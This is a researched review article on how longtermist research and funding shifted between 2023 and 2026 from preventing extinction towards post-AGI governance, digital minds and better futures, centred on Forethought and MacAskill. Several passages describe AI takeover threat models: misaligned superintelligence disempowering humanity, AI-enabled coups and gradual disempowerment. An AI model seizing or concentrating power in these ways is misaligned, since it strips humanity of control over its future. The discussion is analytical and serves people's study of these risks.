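# From preventing extinction to improving the future: flourishing-focused and post-AGI governance work in longtermism, 2023 to 2026

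## Longtermism and its early focus on extinction

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. This definition is from the philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) introduced the idea to general readers. He means "long-term" literally, as the book's subtitle, "A million-year view", indicates (Plant, 2023). Longtermists argue that people who will live later matter as much as people alive now, that there may be an enormous number of them, and that some present choices will affect how their lives go. Most longtermist work developed in or near effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good.

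For about twenty years, longtermism in practice mostly meant trying to prevent human extinction and to stop AI systems from taking control of the world. Between 2023 and 2026, some longtermist researchers and funders, a number of them in new organisations, turned to how good the future will be if humanity survives. They asked who would hold power after advanced AI, how societies should treat digital minds (AI systems or simulated beings that may have interests of their own), and how people could reason and decide better. To the extent that they disagree with earlier longtermists, they dispute an older argument for putting survival first.

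That argument usually comes with a stronger form of longtermism. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argued that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which they took to begin roughly a century from now. They limited the claim to the most important decisions, such as how a society or a donor spends money and which career a person chooses. They argued that in those decisions, any option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and that most of its benefit comes in the far future. A person can hold the weaker view without the stronger one by treating the far future as one serious priority among several.

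Both forms rely on expected value, the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A programme certain to save 10 lives has an expected value of 10 lives. A programme with a 1% chance of saving 5,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 50 lives, so it ranks higher even though it will probably achieve nothing. Longtermist calculations use the same method, with much larger stakes and much smaller probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill conceded that their case may depend on treating very small probabilities in this way.

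### The Astronomical Waste argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) began by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. With simulated minds, the figure rises to about 10^29 lives per second. Anyone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible would seem obliged to put faster technological progress ahead of almost everything else.

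Bostrom instead concluded that, for someone who counts all lives equally, whenever they occur, maximising expected welfare means following the rule "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do now is likely to move the date of settlement by more than years or decades. A catastrophe that prevents settlement would forfeit all of those billions of years. He therefore judged that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years. Settling a decade earlier would gain only one hundred-millionth of a billion years.

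Bostrom listed the argument's premises. Future lives have to be worth living. Welfare has to add up across people, so that a happy life counts for no less because many others exist, and when that life occurs must not matter. He thought the last two conditions could be relaxed slightly. The argument changes more on a "person-affecting" view, under which creating additional happy people has no value in itself. Extinction would then be bad chiefly because it cuts short the lives of people who already exist, by perhaps 40 years each, a harm in the same range as world poverty or disease. If some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, someone who holds this view has to weigh faster technological progress against safety.

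Greaves and MacAskill tested the argument on smaller futures. They compared several ways of reducing catastrophic risk, the most important of which concerns AI, with anti-malarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals of their own would permanently seize control from humans. AI safety is the technical and policy work that aims to stop AI systems from causing catastrophe, chiefly through misaligned goals or misuse.

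They assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and supposed that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, lowering the absolute risk by 0.001 percentage points. If there would otherwise be 10^14 future lives (ten billion per century for a million years, all on Earth), the spending saves a billion lives in expectation, or 100 lives per $100.

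| Expected lives gained per $100 | 10^14 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^24 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the smallest estimate of the future's size, asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness are both less cost-effective than bednets. Only work on AI risk is more cost-effective, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged that there is no hard quantitative evidence for it. The case for longtermism on this cautious estimate therefore depends on the intervention with the weakest data.

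Effective altruists rank causes by scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much extra effort would achieve), and the AI estimate illustrates all three. Scale comes from the number of future lives and the 0.1% risk. The case for neglectedness rests on finding only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, Open Philanthropy, which spent under $30 million a year on it. Tractability is the guess that spending $1 billion would avert one catastrophe in a hundred.

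Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objected that such calculations overstate, by many orders of magnitude, the value of reducing risk. In one case he took from Bostrom's later work, a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, and cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. That cut has to apply to the total risk over the billion years, since a civilisation that survives one disaster can still be destroyed by a later one. To have even a millionth of a per cent chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to bring the risk below two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, about a hundred thousand times higher.

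Thorstad then reworked a published estimate for biosecurity, in which a $250 billion programme cuts biological risk by 1%. One version put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life. When he added other dangers, for a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, because people saved from a plague would soon die from one of those other dangers. Good global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life. With a total risk of 1% per century, the same correction barely changes the original cost, but the cost rises to between $1,800 and $5,000 if the programme lowers the risk for only one century.

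Much therefore depends on whether the risk falls. Longtermists often reply that it is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, a hypothesis that Thorstad largely set aside in this paper. His objection also applies to efforts to improve the future rather than prolong it, because better institutions are worth astronomically more than their near-term benefits only if there are a great many centuries for them to improve.

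### Extinction, existential catastrophe and trajectory change

A picture from Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, helps to keep the terms apart. Draw a curve with time on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, how much value humanity is realising at each moment. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve, which equals its average height multiplied by its length:

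V = ∫ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

where v(t) is the height at time t, v̄ the average height and τ the duration. This assumes that value at different times can be added together, which some theories of population ethics deny.

Extinction risk is the risk that the human species dies out, for instance after a very large asteroid impact. Existential risk covers both extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so humanity could survive an existential catastrophe and continue for a billion years in a state of very little value.

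The usual example of an existential catastrophe without extinction is a stable world dictatorship. Greaves and MacAskill described a scenario in which an authoritarian country develops superintelligence well before its rivals and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellion, an AI army prevents a coup, and before the leader dies he hands power to an AI successor with his own goals. The population could be huge and could spread to other stars, but if the regime never falls, humanity loses most of what it might have achieved. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds the case of a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves some humans much as we conserve giant pandas.

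A trajectory change, in the narrower sense, is a lasting change in how good the future is that does not come from preventing an existential catastrophe. Suppose the drafters of a permanent world constitution choose slightly worse rules, and every later century is 1% less good as a result. The curve is just as long but slightly lower, and V falls by 1%. This is about the same expected loss as an extra percentage point of near-term extinction risk. Speeding up progress is a different kind of change, because it brings later stages of the curve forward.

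Definitions of "trajectory change" vary. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change, while *Past and future trajectory changes* reserves the term for improvements by other means. The narrower sense is more useful when the two kinds of work compete for money and people.

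Preventing existential catastrophes has a clear advantage as a goal, because the effects do not fade over the centuries. Ord explains this by three facts: such catastrophes could happen in our own time, they would rule out recovery, and concerted action could prevent them. A smaller change has to last just as long to compete.

### What the early authors put first

Bostrom prioritised reducing existential risk, and later condensed this advice into a rule of thumb, "Maxipok": maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. In his doctoral thesis at Rutgers, Beckstead instead argued that what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the general trajectory along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years.

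Beckstead accepted that, leaving indirect effects aside, reducing existential risk does more good than speeding up progress or providing ordinary near-term benefits. But Bostrom's argument had compared it only with those two alternatives. Lasting changes in values or social norms might make the future better by a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth, and Beckstead saw no clear reason to think such changes less worthy of attention than existential risk. He granted that averting a catastrophe would achieve more than a small trajectory change, but thought the small change might be much easier to bring about.

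Yet much of the thesis is about existential risk. Beckstead explained that people can work on it while knowing very little about the far future, that the threats are real, that markets and governments have weak incentives to deal with them, and that readers find the subject easier to grasp. The effects of trajectory changes were harder to predict. The framers of the US Constitution could have known that their decisions might last, but they could hardly have known which clause would matter two centuries later, and nobody could have foreseen the effects of the life of Jesus. So he recommended indirect measures such as better education, better science, better politics and the spread of humanitarian values. These are sensible aims, but a small group of philosophers and donors could not easily turn them into a distinct programme, which probably helps explain longtermism's early focus on extinction.

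Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) centred on existential risk. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with AI whose goals conflict with ours as the largest single source, at one in ten. In a chapter written after the book, he also wrote that better values now could guide humanity for millions of years if values become locked in (effectively permanent), and he cited a passage of *The Precipice* on the point.

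*What We Owe the Future* gave more equal weight to survival, as the way to have more future, and trajectory change, as the way to have a better one. In *Announcing What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill (2022) called the book a complement to *The Precipice* and said that it went beyond "the familiar topics of AI and extinction risk" to topics including value lock-in, civilisational collapse and technological stagnation. His main historical example was the abolition of slavery, which he thought might not have been inevitable. Some sympathetic readers doubted that such cases amounted to a plan. Asterisk's reviewer, in a piece also titled *What We Owe The Future*, agreed that we can predictably help future people, but not by the pathways MacAskill had laid out.

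The idea of improving the future therefore appeared in print early, but for years it drew little dedicated work. Greaves and MacAskill used AI as their example of how to make a surviving civilisation better, and mentioned the values on which the world converges and the risk of a totalitarian world government only in a footnote. The organisations they listed for donors and researchers dealt with asteroids, pandemics and AI. Beckstead suggested in an online comment that people should classify AI under long-term lock-in and path dependence instead of global catastrophic risk. As late as 2025, Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, the first in a series of essays arguing for work on the quality of the future, described such work as more neglected than work on survival, even among longtermists, though this is an advocate's impression, unsupported by any count of people or funding.

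## New organisations and research programmes, 2023 to 2026

The new work began with lists of problems that few people were studying. In January 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* on his blog, Cold Takes. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, already had its own research field. Karnofsky had argued earlier that AI might speed up science and technology enough to make this the most important century in human history. He now asked what besides misalignment would determine whether the century went well. In a guide to his AI posts, he wrote that many of these other issues "seem very important but have gotten almost no attention".

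A year later Lukas Finnveden, who wrote reports for Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, published *Project Ideas* (2024), a series on projects that people could start. The governance part, dated 3 January, starts from the possibility that AI will make technology advance at least thirty times faster, when governments can barely keep up with the present pace. Other parts cover how people form beliefs, the rights of digital minds, and backup plans in case AI turns out misaligned. Forethought now hosts the series. His favourite projects included an organisation that would use AI to investigate important questions and a campaign for laws against harmful AI persuasion. For digital minds, he suggested developing existing proposals for AI companies in enough detail to make them easy to adopt.

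Meanwhile, the institutions where such ideas had developed were disappearing. In April 2024 the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded in 2005. Forethought's *Donate* page lists two others that no longer exist: the Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, and the Worldview Investigations team, which Open Philanthropy apparently merged into another research group. The Global Priorities Institute had shown some interest in the newer questions. Its research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* included repressive, long-lived dictatorships built with AI among the catastrophes for scholars to examine.

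### Forethought's first year

Forethought, a non-profit company in Oxford, took over much of this work. It grew out of a series of seminars and began work in mid-2024 with four co-founders: William MacAskill, Tom Davidson, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Davidson came from the Worldview Investigations team, and Dalton, Forethought's director, had previously run the Centre for Effective Altruism. The group built its administration on that of an older body, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, in which MacAskill had also been involved.

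The founders announced the group in March 2025. In their launch post, *Forethought*, they described its field as AI macrostrategy, meaning research on the largest strategic questions that advanced AI raises. They modelled the group on the Future of Humanity Institute and the Worldview Investigations team. They planned to stay small, write mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and leave direct work with policymakers to others. They thought the most likely time for AI to start doing most AI research and development was two to eight years away.

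The founders set out two lines of research. The first was how to prepare for an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. It covered the control of new weapons, the command of automated armies, the rights of digital beings and the danger of dictatorship. The second was how to reach a near-best future, one with most of the value that could feasibly be achieved. This included how to divide resources in space and how to design what MacAskill calls a viatopia, a state of society from which people could steer towards a very good future without having to agree on one in advance. They said they were not confident that these were the best ways to frame the work.

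Only the second line is distinctively longtermist, since people who don't care about the far future can still want to prevent a coup in the next few years. Accordingly, Forethought's *About us* page describes a nonprofit working on the transition to a world with superintelligent AI and never uses the word "longtermism". The launch post does use it, noting that most explicitly longtermist work had focused on avoiding existential catastrophe and that reaching a near-best future "might be even more important".

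MacAskill gave his own reasons in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he co-founded. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed soon by an intelligence explosion. He had also attended seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, and had since seen how influential that early work on misalignment became. He hoped early work on other AI problems might have a similar influence.

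Forethought launched alongside *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a long paper that set its agenda. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that many different problems would arise if AI compressed a century of technological progress into about a decade. They also asked which of these need work beforehand and which can wait until superintelligent AI can help. Their candidates for early work included better government decision-making, the treatment of digital minds, and rules for space.

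In the same month the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, held a debate week on whether to work on survival or on the quality of the future. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) invited any user to question a panel that included MacAskill and Tyler John. One of Tremlett's sample questions was whether any work to raise the value of the future has as much broad moral support as preventing extinction. The debate involved more people than the few who had been writing about the choice.

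In April 2025, Forethought published its next major report, on AI-enabled coups. In it, Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group might use AI to seize power, and proposed safeguards for companies and governments. Earlier that spring, Forethought had published work on whether automating AI research would cause explosive software progress, and on AI tools that could help people avoid catastrophes.

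The fullest statement of the longtermist position is *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of five essays and a supplement published on 3 August 2025. The two essays after the introduction, written with Fin Moorhouse, are *No Easy Eutopia*, on how narrow a range of futures would count as mostly great, and *Convergence and Compromise*, on whether society would tend towards that range without special effort. *Persistent Path-Dependence* addresses the worry that the effects of present efforts will fade over time. The supplement, written with Philip Trammell, compares the value of improving the future with the value of survival.

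The last main essay, *How to Make the Future Better*, covers practical steps, starting with ways to prevent autocracy after AGI. In it, MacAskill calls the whole perspective "still embryonic" and ends with a research agenda. The description is fair, since the field's central text was only just appearing, more than two years after Karnofsky's list.

### Work outside Forethought

Some of the work on life after AGI began elsewhere, with little reference to longtermism. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about how people might lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. Duvenaud also helped organise a workshop on post-AGI outcomes later that year.

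*Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* covers thirteen talks spanning philosophy, political science, law and computer science. Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy, asked whether decent people could compete with "locusts", his word for agents who want to turn all resources into copies of themselves as fast as possible. Richard Ngo assumed that future beings would differ greatly in power and intelligence, and proposed the parent-child relationship as a model for how they might live together.

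Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on how competition between states sometimes forces governments to treat their own citizens badly. This matters after AGI because a state that no longer needs its people's labour may have less reason to look after them. Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, disagreed, using a model from evolutionary game theory. He argued that with only two states, there is a stable outcome in which citizens keep their welfare. The result is narrow because it depends on the number of competitors, but it made the pessimistic argument easier to test.

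Other speakers dealt with existing institutions. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust spoke about where AI might concentrate wealth and what evidence could show where the economy is heading. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a lawyer at the University of British Columbia, compared aligning AI with the older problem of making corporations serve the public. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation discussed upgrades to democratic institutions, such as AI delegates that would act for citizens. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the AI research group Transluce, suggested filling the internet with examples of AI acting on good values, so that future models learn from them in training.

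The organiser was unimpressed by the field. He thought nobody had offered an especially plausible way for human interests to survive AGI, and the best available plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He had hoped the workshop would make the lack of a good plan obvious, but worried that it might instead give the impression that experts had the problem under control.

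The organisers scheduled the next workshop, "Post-AGI Culture, Economics, and Governance", for 3 December 2025 in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They announced speakers including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University. They listed the economist Anton Korinek and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy as tentative. Few on this list represented longtermist organisations, and the summary does not present the workshops as a longtermist project.

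The shortage of positive plans continued into 2026. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an EA Forum post, sorted existing proposals into five overlapping groups. In one, abundance makes cooperation more attractive than conflict. In another, people with different values live under rules that guarantee everyone the right to leave. The post's main criticism was that such visions usually describe an end state but leave out the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing quickly and it is not yet settled who will hold power.

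80,000 Hours gave the newer topics a much larger audience. In its problem profiles, it advises readers on which issues to build a career around, and by late 2025 it ranked extreme power concentration second. Its profile *Extreme power concentration* begins with present inequality, including the more than 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, then argues that advanced AI could concentrate power far more severely. *New 80k problem profile*, its writer's announcement on the EA Forum, called it one of the only general accounts of the risk.

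Forethought says that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on the new ranking. This is good evidence that the ideas spread, but weaker evidence that outsiders examined them and agreed. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Global Priorities Institute, and the claim comes from a page that asks for donations. On the same page, Forethought says that its research inspired a venture capital fund for AI safety and that its staff advise AI companies.

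The number of groups working full time on the subject remained small. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* named only Forethought, Formation Research and the author's own group, EuroSafeAI, apart from some scattered work.

Separate organisations worked on digital minds. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit, studies whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. In its plans for 2026, Rethink Priorities, a larger research organisation, described digital consciousness as an emerging area that it wanted to enter before the field became crowded. Rethink Priorities does not present itself as longtermist, and works on animal welfare and global health as well as longtermist priorities.

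### MacAskill's proposal to effective altruists

In October 2025 MacAskill published *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, first written as a memo for the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people who help run the effective altruism movement. He proposed that the movement adopt "making the transition to a post-AGI society go well" as a major part of its mission, though far from the only part. He offered this as an alternative to two views he kept meeting. Some people, especially in AI safety, regarded effective altruism as a legacy movement that would fade away, while others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and charitable giving.

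MacAskill described the movement's existing menu of causes as having five items: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risk, and "meta" work that supports the movement itself. His illustrative new menu had sixteen, including those five. Three of the additions concerned AI systems' character (the dispositions that companies build into them), their welfare, and their economic and political rights. Two concerned human judgment, covering the danger of AI-driven persuasion and the use of AI to improve reasoning and coordination. The political additions were AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy, and gradual disempowerment. The last three were space governance, macrostrategy, and s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). MacAskill did not rank these causes or propose to fund them equally.

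He did suggest how much of the movement's attention the new areas should take up.

| Part of the movement | Suggested share | What the share would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching material | 30% or more | Causes beyond AI safety, biological risk, animal welfare and global health |
| Online public debate | About 50% | Making the transition to a post-AGI society go well |
| People's main work now | 15%, later 30% or more | Causes outside the movement's "classic" ones |
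| People's possible future work | 50% or more | Readiness to consider moving into those causes within a few years |

These figures are rough judgments. MacAskill put "maybe" in front of the main ones and gave no calculation. They also measure different things. He wanted the topic to take up a larger share of public debate than of teaching partly because new ideas about AGI attract more interest, so the public debate figure partly reflects interest rather than importance. The figure for people's main work bears most directly on AI safety, but he did not say which existing cause should lose staff.

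His main argument was that most of the areas he wanted to add were neglected. AI safety had fellowships to train newcomers, and some employers offered starting packages worth around $1 million a year, including shares, while most of these other areas had almost no way for newcomers to enter. He concluded that someone entering one of them would generally do more good than an additional researcher in technical safety or safety-related governance. He also thought that the habits effective altruists try to cultivate, such as changing one's mind quickly and comparing problems by their size, are especially useful in these areas.

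Another of his reasons was the health of the movement. MacAskill found its online discussion "intellectually adrift" and thought that unanswered questions would draw talented people back. He blamed part of the decline on a habit of protecting the movement's image, which took hold after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. He also worried that "principles-first" effective altruism, which starts from the movement's principles rather than a fixed set of causes, had in practice become a cover for keeping the usual causes. The movement's need for new topics is not evidence that these are the right ones, although a livelier movement might well do more good.

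MacAskill acknowledged that the new areas could not yet absorb many people, because few organisations existed to employ them. For a while, he expected a lot of discussion and a few people building the field, while most followed other careers and prepared to switch later. The situation reminded him of work on AI takeover and biological risk around 2014. He conceded that his main arguments might look very weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover very likely, but said that several people with much higher estimates than his agreed with him to some degree. He planned to keep his own focus for five years and then reassess it.

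### Forethought in 2026

Forethought was expanding when the memo appeared. At its launch, two wealthy donors had given it enough money to last until about March 2026. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought sought another $3.9 million. It set a basic budget of $4.1 million for 2026, enough for about 13 full-time posts, and a larger one of $5.1 million for 16. It now lists 14 staff, including all four founders.

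Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, both recommended Forethought to donors in their networks. Dalton (2025) reports in *Forethought has room for more funding* that Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Coefficient's money, decided that the work did not fit its preferences at the time, but says he cannot speak to its reasons. Forethought also advises companies trying to build AGI. In the discussion of Dalton's post, Sidhu-Brar said that Forethought accepts donations from employees of such companies and monitors the share of its income that they provide.

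For 2026, Forethought planned more research on AI character, coups, better futures and space. It also planned AI safety research on whether people could reduce the risk of a takeover by making deals with misaligned AI systems.

The year began with several theoretical pieces. Forethought's page on William MacAskill dates his essay on viatopia to 7 January and *Beyond Existential Risk*, written with Guive Assadi, to 21 January. *Beyond Existential Risk* criticised Bostrom's Maxipok rule. A series on whether countries should build AGI together followed on 26 January and included a study of AGI and world government, written with Hadshar.

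By spring the emphasis had become more practical. In March MacAskill and Davidson wrote about the importance of AI character, and MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, a list of projects for other people to start. One project near the top of the list is an independent organisation that would test AI systems for traits such as honesty and appropriate refusal, and hold AI companies to their own published standards. Some of the summer's podcast episodes listed on Forethought's *Follow our research* page discussed whether large donors should save their money for the intelligence explosion and whether people should hand the most important decisions to AI.

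Forethought's most recent work covers more than flourishing, the subject it is known for. Between 17 October and 18 November 2026, it published twelve newsletter items. Three were about the speed of AI progress. In one of these, James Tillman argued that dangerous abilities are harder to rule out when models keep improving as they use far more computing power on a task than they did in training. In another, Avi Parrack argued that the United States has room to slow its AI research because its real advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI. Two items were about space, including one on whether the first country to establish itself there could shut out the rest. Stefan Torges wrote about weak points in military AI command and about paths to extreme power concentration. Separate articles covered AI behaviour and automated alignment research.

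Only two of the twelve were mainly about how to reach a very good future. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges considered the proposal that humanity should deliberate at length before settling on its values, and argued that AI can speed up learning but not the process by which people change. The other was a podcast episode, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), in which MacAskill and Mia Taylor discussed spending charitable money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, and why wealthy donors should consider letting others decide how to give their money away.

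## How far people and money have moved, and why

New organisations and essays show what a few dozen people did, but not whether longtermists in general changed their priorities. Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), posted on the EA Forum on 19 May, makes the most direct claim that they did. She wrote that a decade earlier, people who wanted the universe to flourish trillions of years from now very often worked on preventing events that would kill all humans, but that they now worked much more often on dangers they did not expect to cause extinction, such as extreme power concentration. This was her own impression, and she gave no count of people, posts or grants.

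Tobias Häberli of Pivotal, which runs research fellowships, agreed that priorities had shifted over the previous two years. But he thought that effective altruists had been unusually focused on extinction two or three years ago, and that a decade ago they had talked more about positive visions of the long term. If he is right, part of the change is a return to an older pattern, and Hutchinson's comparison with ten years ago uses the wrong baseline. Beckstead's 2013 thesis, which put the general trajectory of civilisation first, is some evidence for Häberli's view, although one thesis is a poor guide to what most people worked on. Hutchinson replied that she had not noticed such a trend. Häberli also mentioned that Pivotal had just announced a biodefence fellowship that focused more narrowly on extinction than most AI safety projects, so not all the movement has been towards flourishing.

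Jordan Arel suggested that part of the change might be in who uses the word "longtermist". Many people who work on extinction had begun to describe their concern as existential risk and dropped the longtermist label, which they saw as a liability. People interested in the long-run trajectory were more likely to keep it. If six out of ten longtermists work on extinction and four of those six stop using the label, the share of longtermists who work on extinction falls from 60% to 33%, though nobody has changed jobs. Hutchinson said she had meant people who had identified as longtermists for years and then changed what they worked on. That would rule out Arel's explanation for those people, but she did not say how many there were.

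The size of the shift also depends on what counts as an extinction risk. MacAskill replied to Hutchinson that AI safety "isn't about preventing 'extinction' in the relevant sense". If AI disempowered humanity, he thought the chance that some humans would still be alive after 2100 was over 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. Keeping them alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, he argued, so only a few AI systems would need to care slightly about it. He also thought that in nearly all such cases AI would go on to settle other stars. He estimated a chance of less than 1% that any event by 2100 would permanently stop Earth-originating life from spreading to the stars. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, objected that there are compelling arguments that disempowerment would most likely lead to extinction.

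On MacAskill's account, longtermists who worked on AI safety were already working mainly on who would guide the future. Someone who moves from preventing AI takeover to preventing human dictatorship has changed their view of which bad ruler is more likely or easier to prevent, but has not abandoned work on survival as he defines it. This does not answer Hutchinson's question, because she mainly compared those two dangers.

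### A survey and a debate week

MacAskill offered some figures in support of Hutchinson's impression. At the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, he asked participants to rank nine areas by where they would assign a highly capable person who could work productively in any of them. Sixteen people answered, and he combined their rankings using Borda scores, which give an area more points the higher each person ranks it and then add them up.

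AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effect on epistemics, coordination and decision-making tied with post-AGI governance for third. Biological risk came fifth, followed by AI character, AI wellbeing and rights, acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate with or affect each other) and space governance.

MacAskill attached "massive caveats" to these results because the sample was tiny and the respondents were probably self-selected. Sixteen answers are too few to establish the order of the top two areas. If nine of the 16 had ranked power concentration above misaligned AI, the share in the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%, even if the sample were random. There is also no earlier survey of the same people, so the ranking cannot be used to measure a change in their views.

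The answers to MacAskill's question show that, by early 2026, some people at a meeting about existential security placed the newer problems alongside the old ones, which might have seemed eccentric a few years earlier. But he asked where one additional person should work, so a respondent could put power concentration first only because so few people work on it, and still want most of the field to stay on misalignment. He also told respondents to assume that the person could do productive work in any area, so the answers don't account for the shortage of jobs and mentors in the newer ones.

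The EA Forum's debate week, from 17 to 23 March 2025, involved many more people, and the main thread drew 175 comments. Participants marked on a scale whether the next person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. Of 21 prominent comments that display a vote, 15 ended on the side of improving the future. Commenters are not a fair sample of voters, and the question's wording makes even this count hard to interpret.

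For *Existential Choices Debate Week*, the organisers defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. Under that definition, an AI that killed every human and then built its own civilisation would not have caused extinction. In a post for the event, MacAskill warned that most AI safety work would therefore count as improving the future, and that few people who understood the wording would vote to prioritise preventing extinction.

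The comments in the *Discussion Thread* support his point. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt strongly favored improving the future, while saying that existential risk from AI "deserves most attention". Another participant ignored the definition because they thought it departed too far from ordinary usage, and voted fairly strongly for preventing extinction. Two people who both prioritized AI takeover could therefore vote on opposite sides. Several others chose better futures because they feared that the future would contain more suffering than happiness, which is a different reason from Forethought's.

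The comments are more useful as a record of people's reasons. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, voted to prioritize preventing extinction. He thought making good futures better was probably more important but much less tractable, and others on his side gave the same reason. So at least some of those who favored preventing extinction accepted that a great deal depends on the quality of the future, and doubted only that anyone knew how to change it. Derek Shiller voted strongly the other way, arguing that everyone has reason to worry about extinction while few people think about how to reach a worthwhile future.

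One user objected to holding the debate at all. The user argued that few projects fall clearly on one side of the question, and that publicly discussing whether to trade off preventing extinction against other goals could alienate people who would otherwise support work on existential risk.

### Where the money goes

Funding has moved much less towards the newer topics than opinion has. In the reply where he gave the survey results, MacAskill estimated that effective altruists and the AI safety community still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled concentration of human power. He adjusted for quality, so an experienced researcher's time counts for more than a beginner's. He gave no calculation and put a question mark after the estimate. He saw the recent interest in power concentration partly as a correction of this imbalance.

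Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has meanwhile increased its spending on the established causes. The figures below come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written by the head of that work.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
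| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving leads research on rigorous alignment. The grant is Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety and is about 39 times Forethought's basic 2026 budget of $4.1 million.

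Coefficient's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

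None of these headline grants is for post-AGI governance, digital minds or the long-run quality of the future. The closest is Epoch's, which will fund new programmes on the economics of AI, among other things. Coefficient's post was about AI safety and biosecurity, so it may omit grants in other areas. Even so, the easiest funding for flourishing work to identify is still Forethought's own, and Coefficient's main funder had chosen not to fund Forethought.

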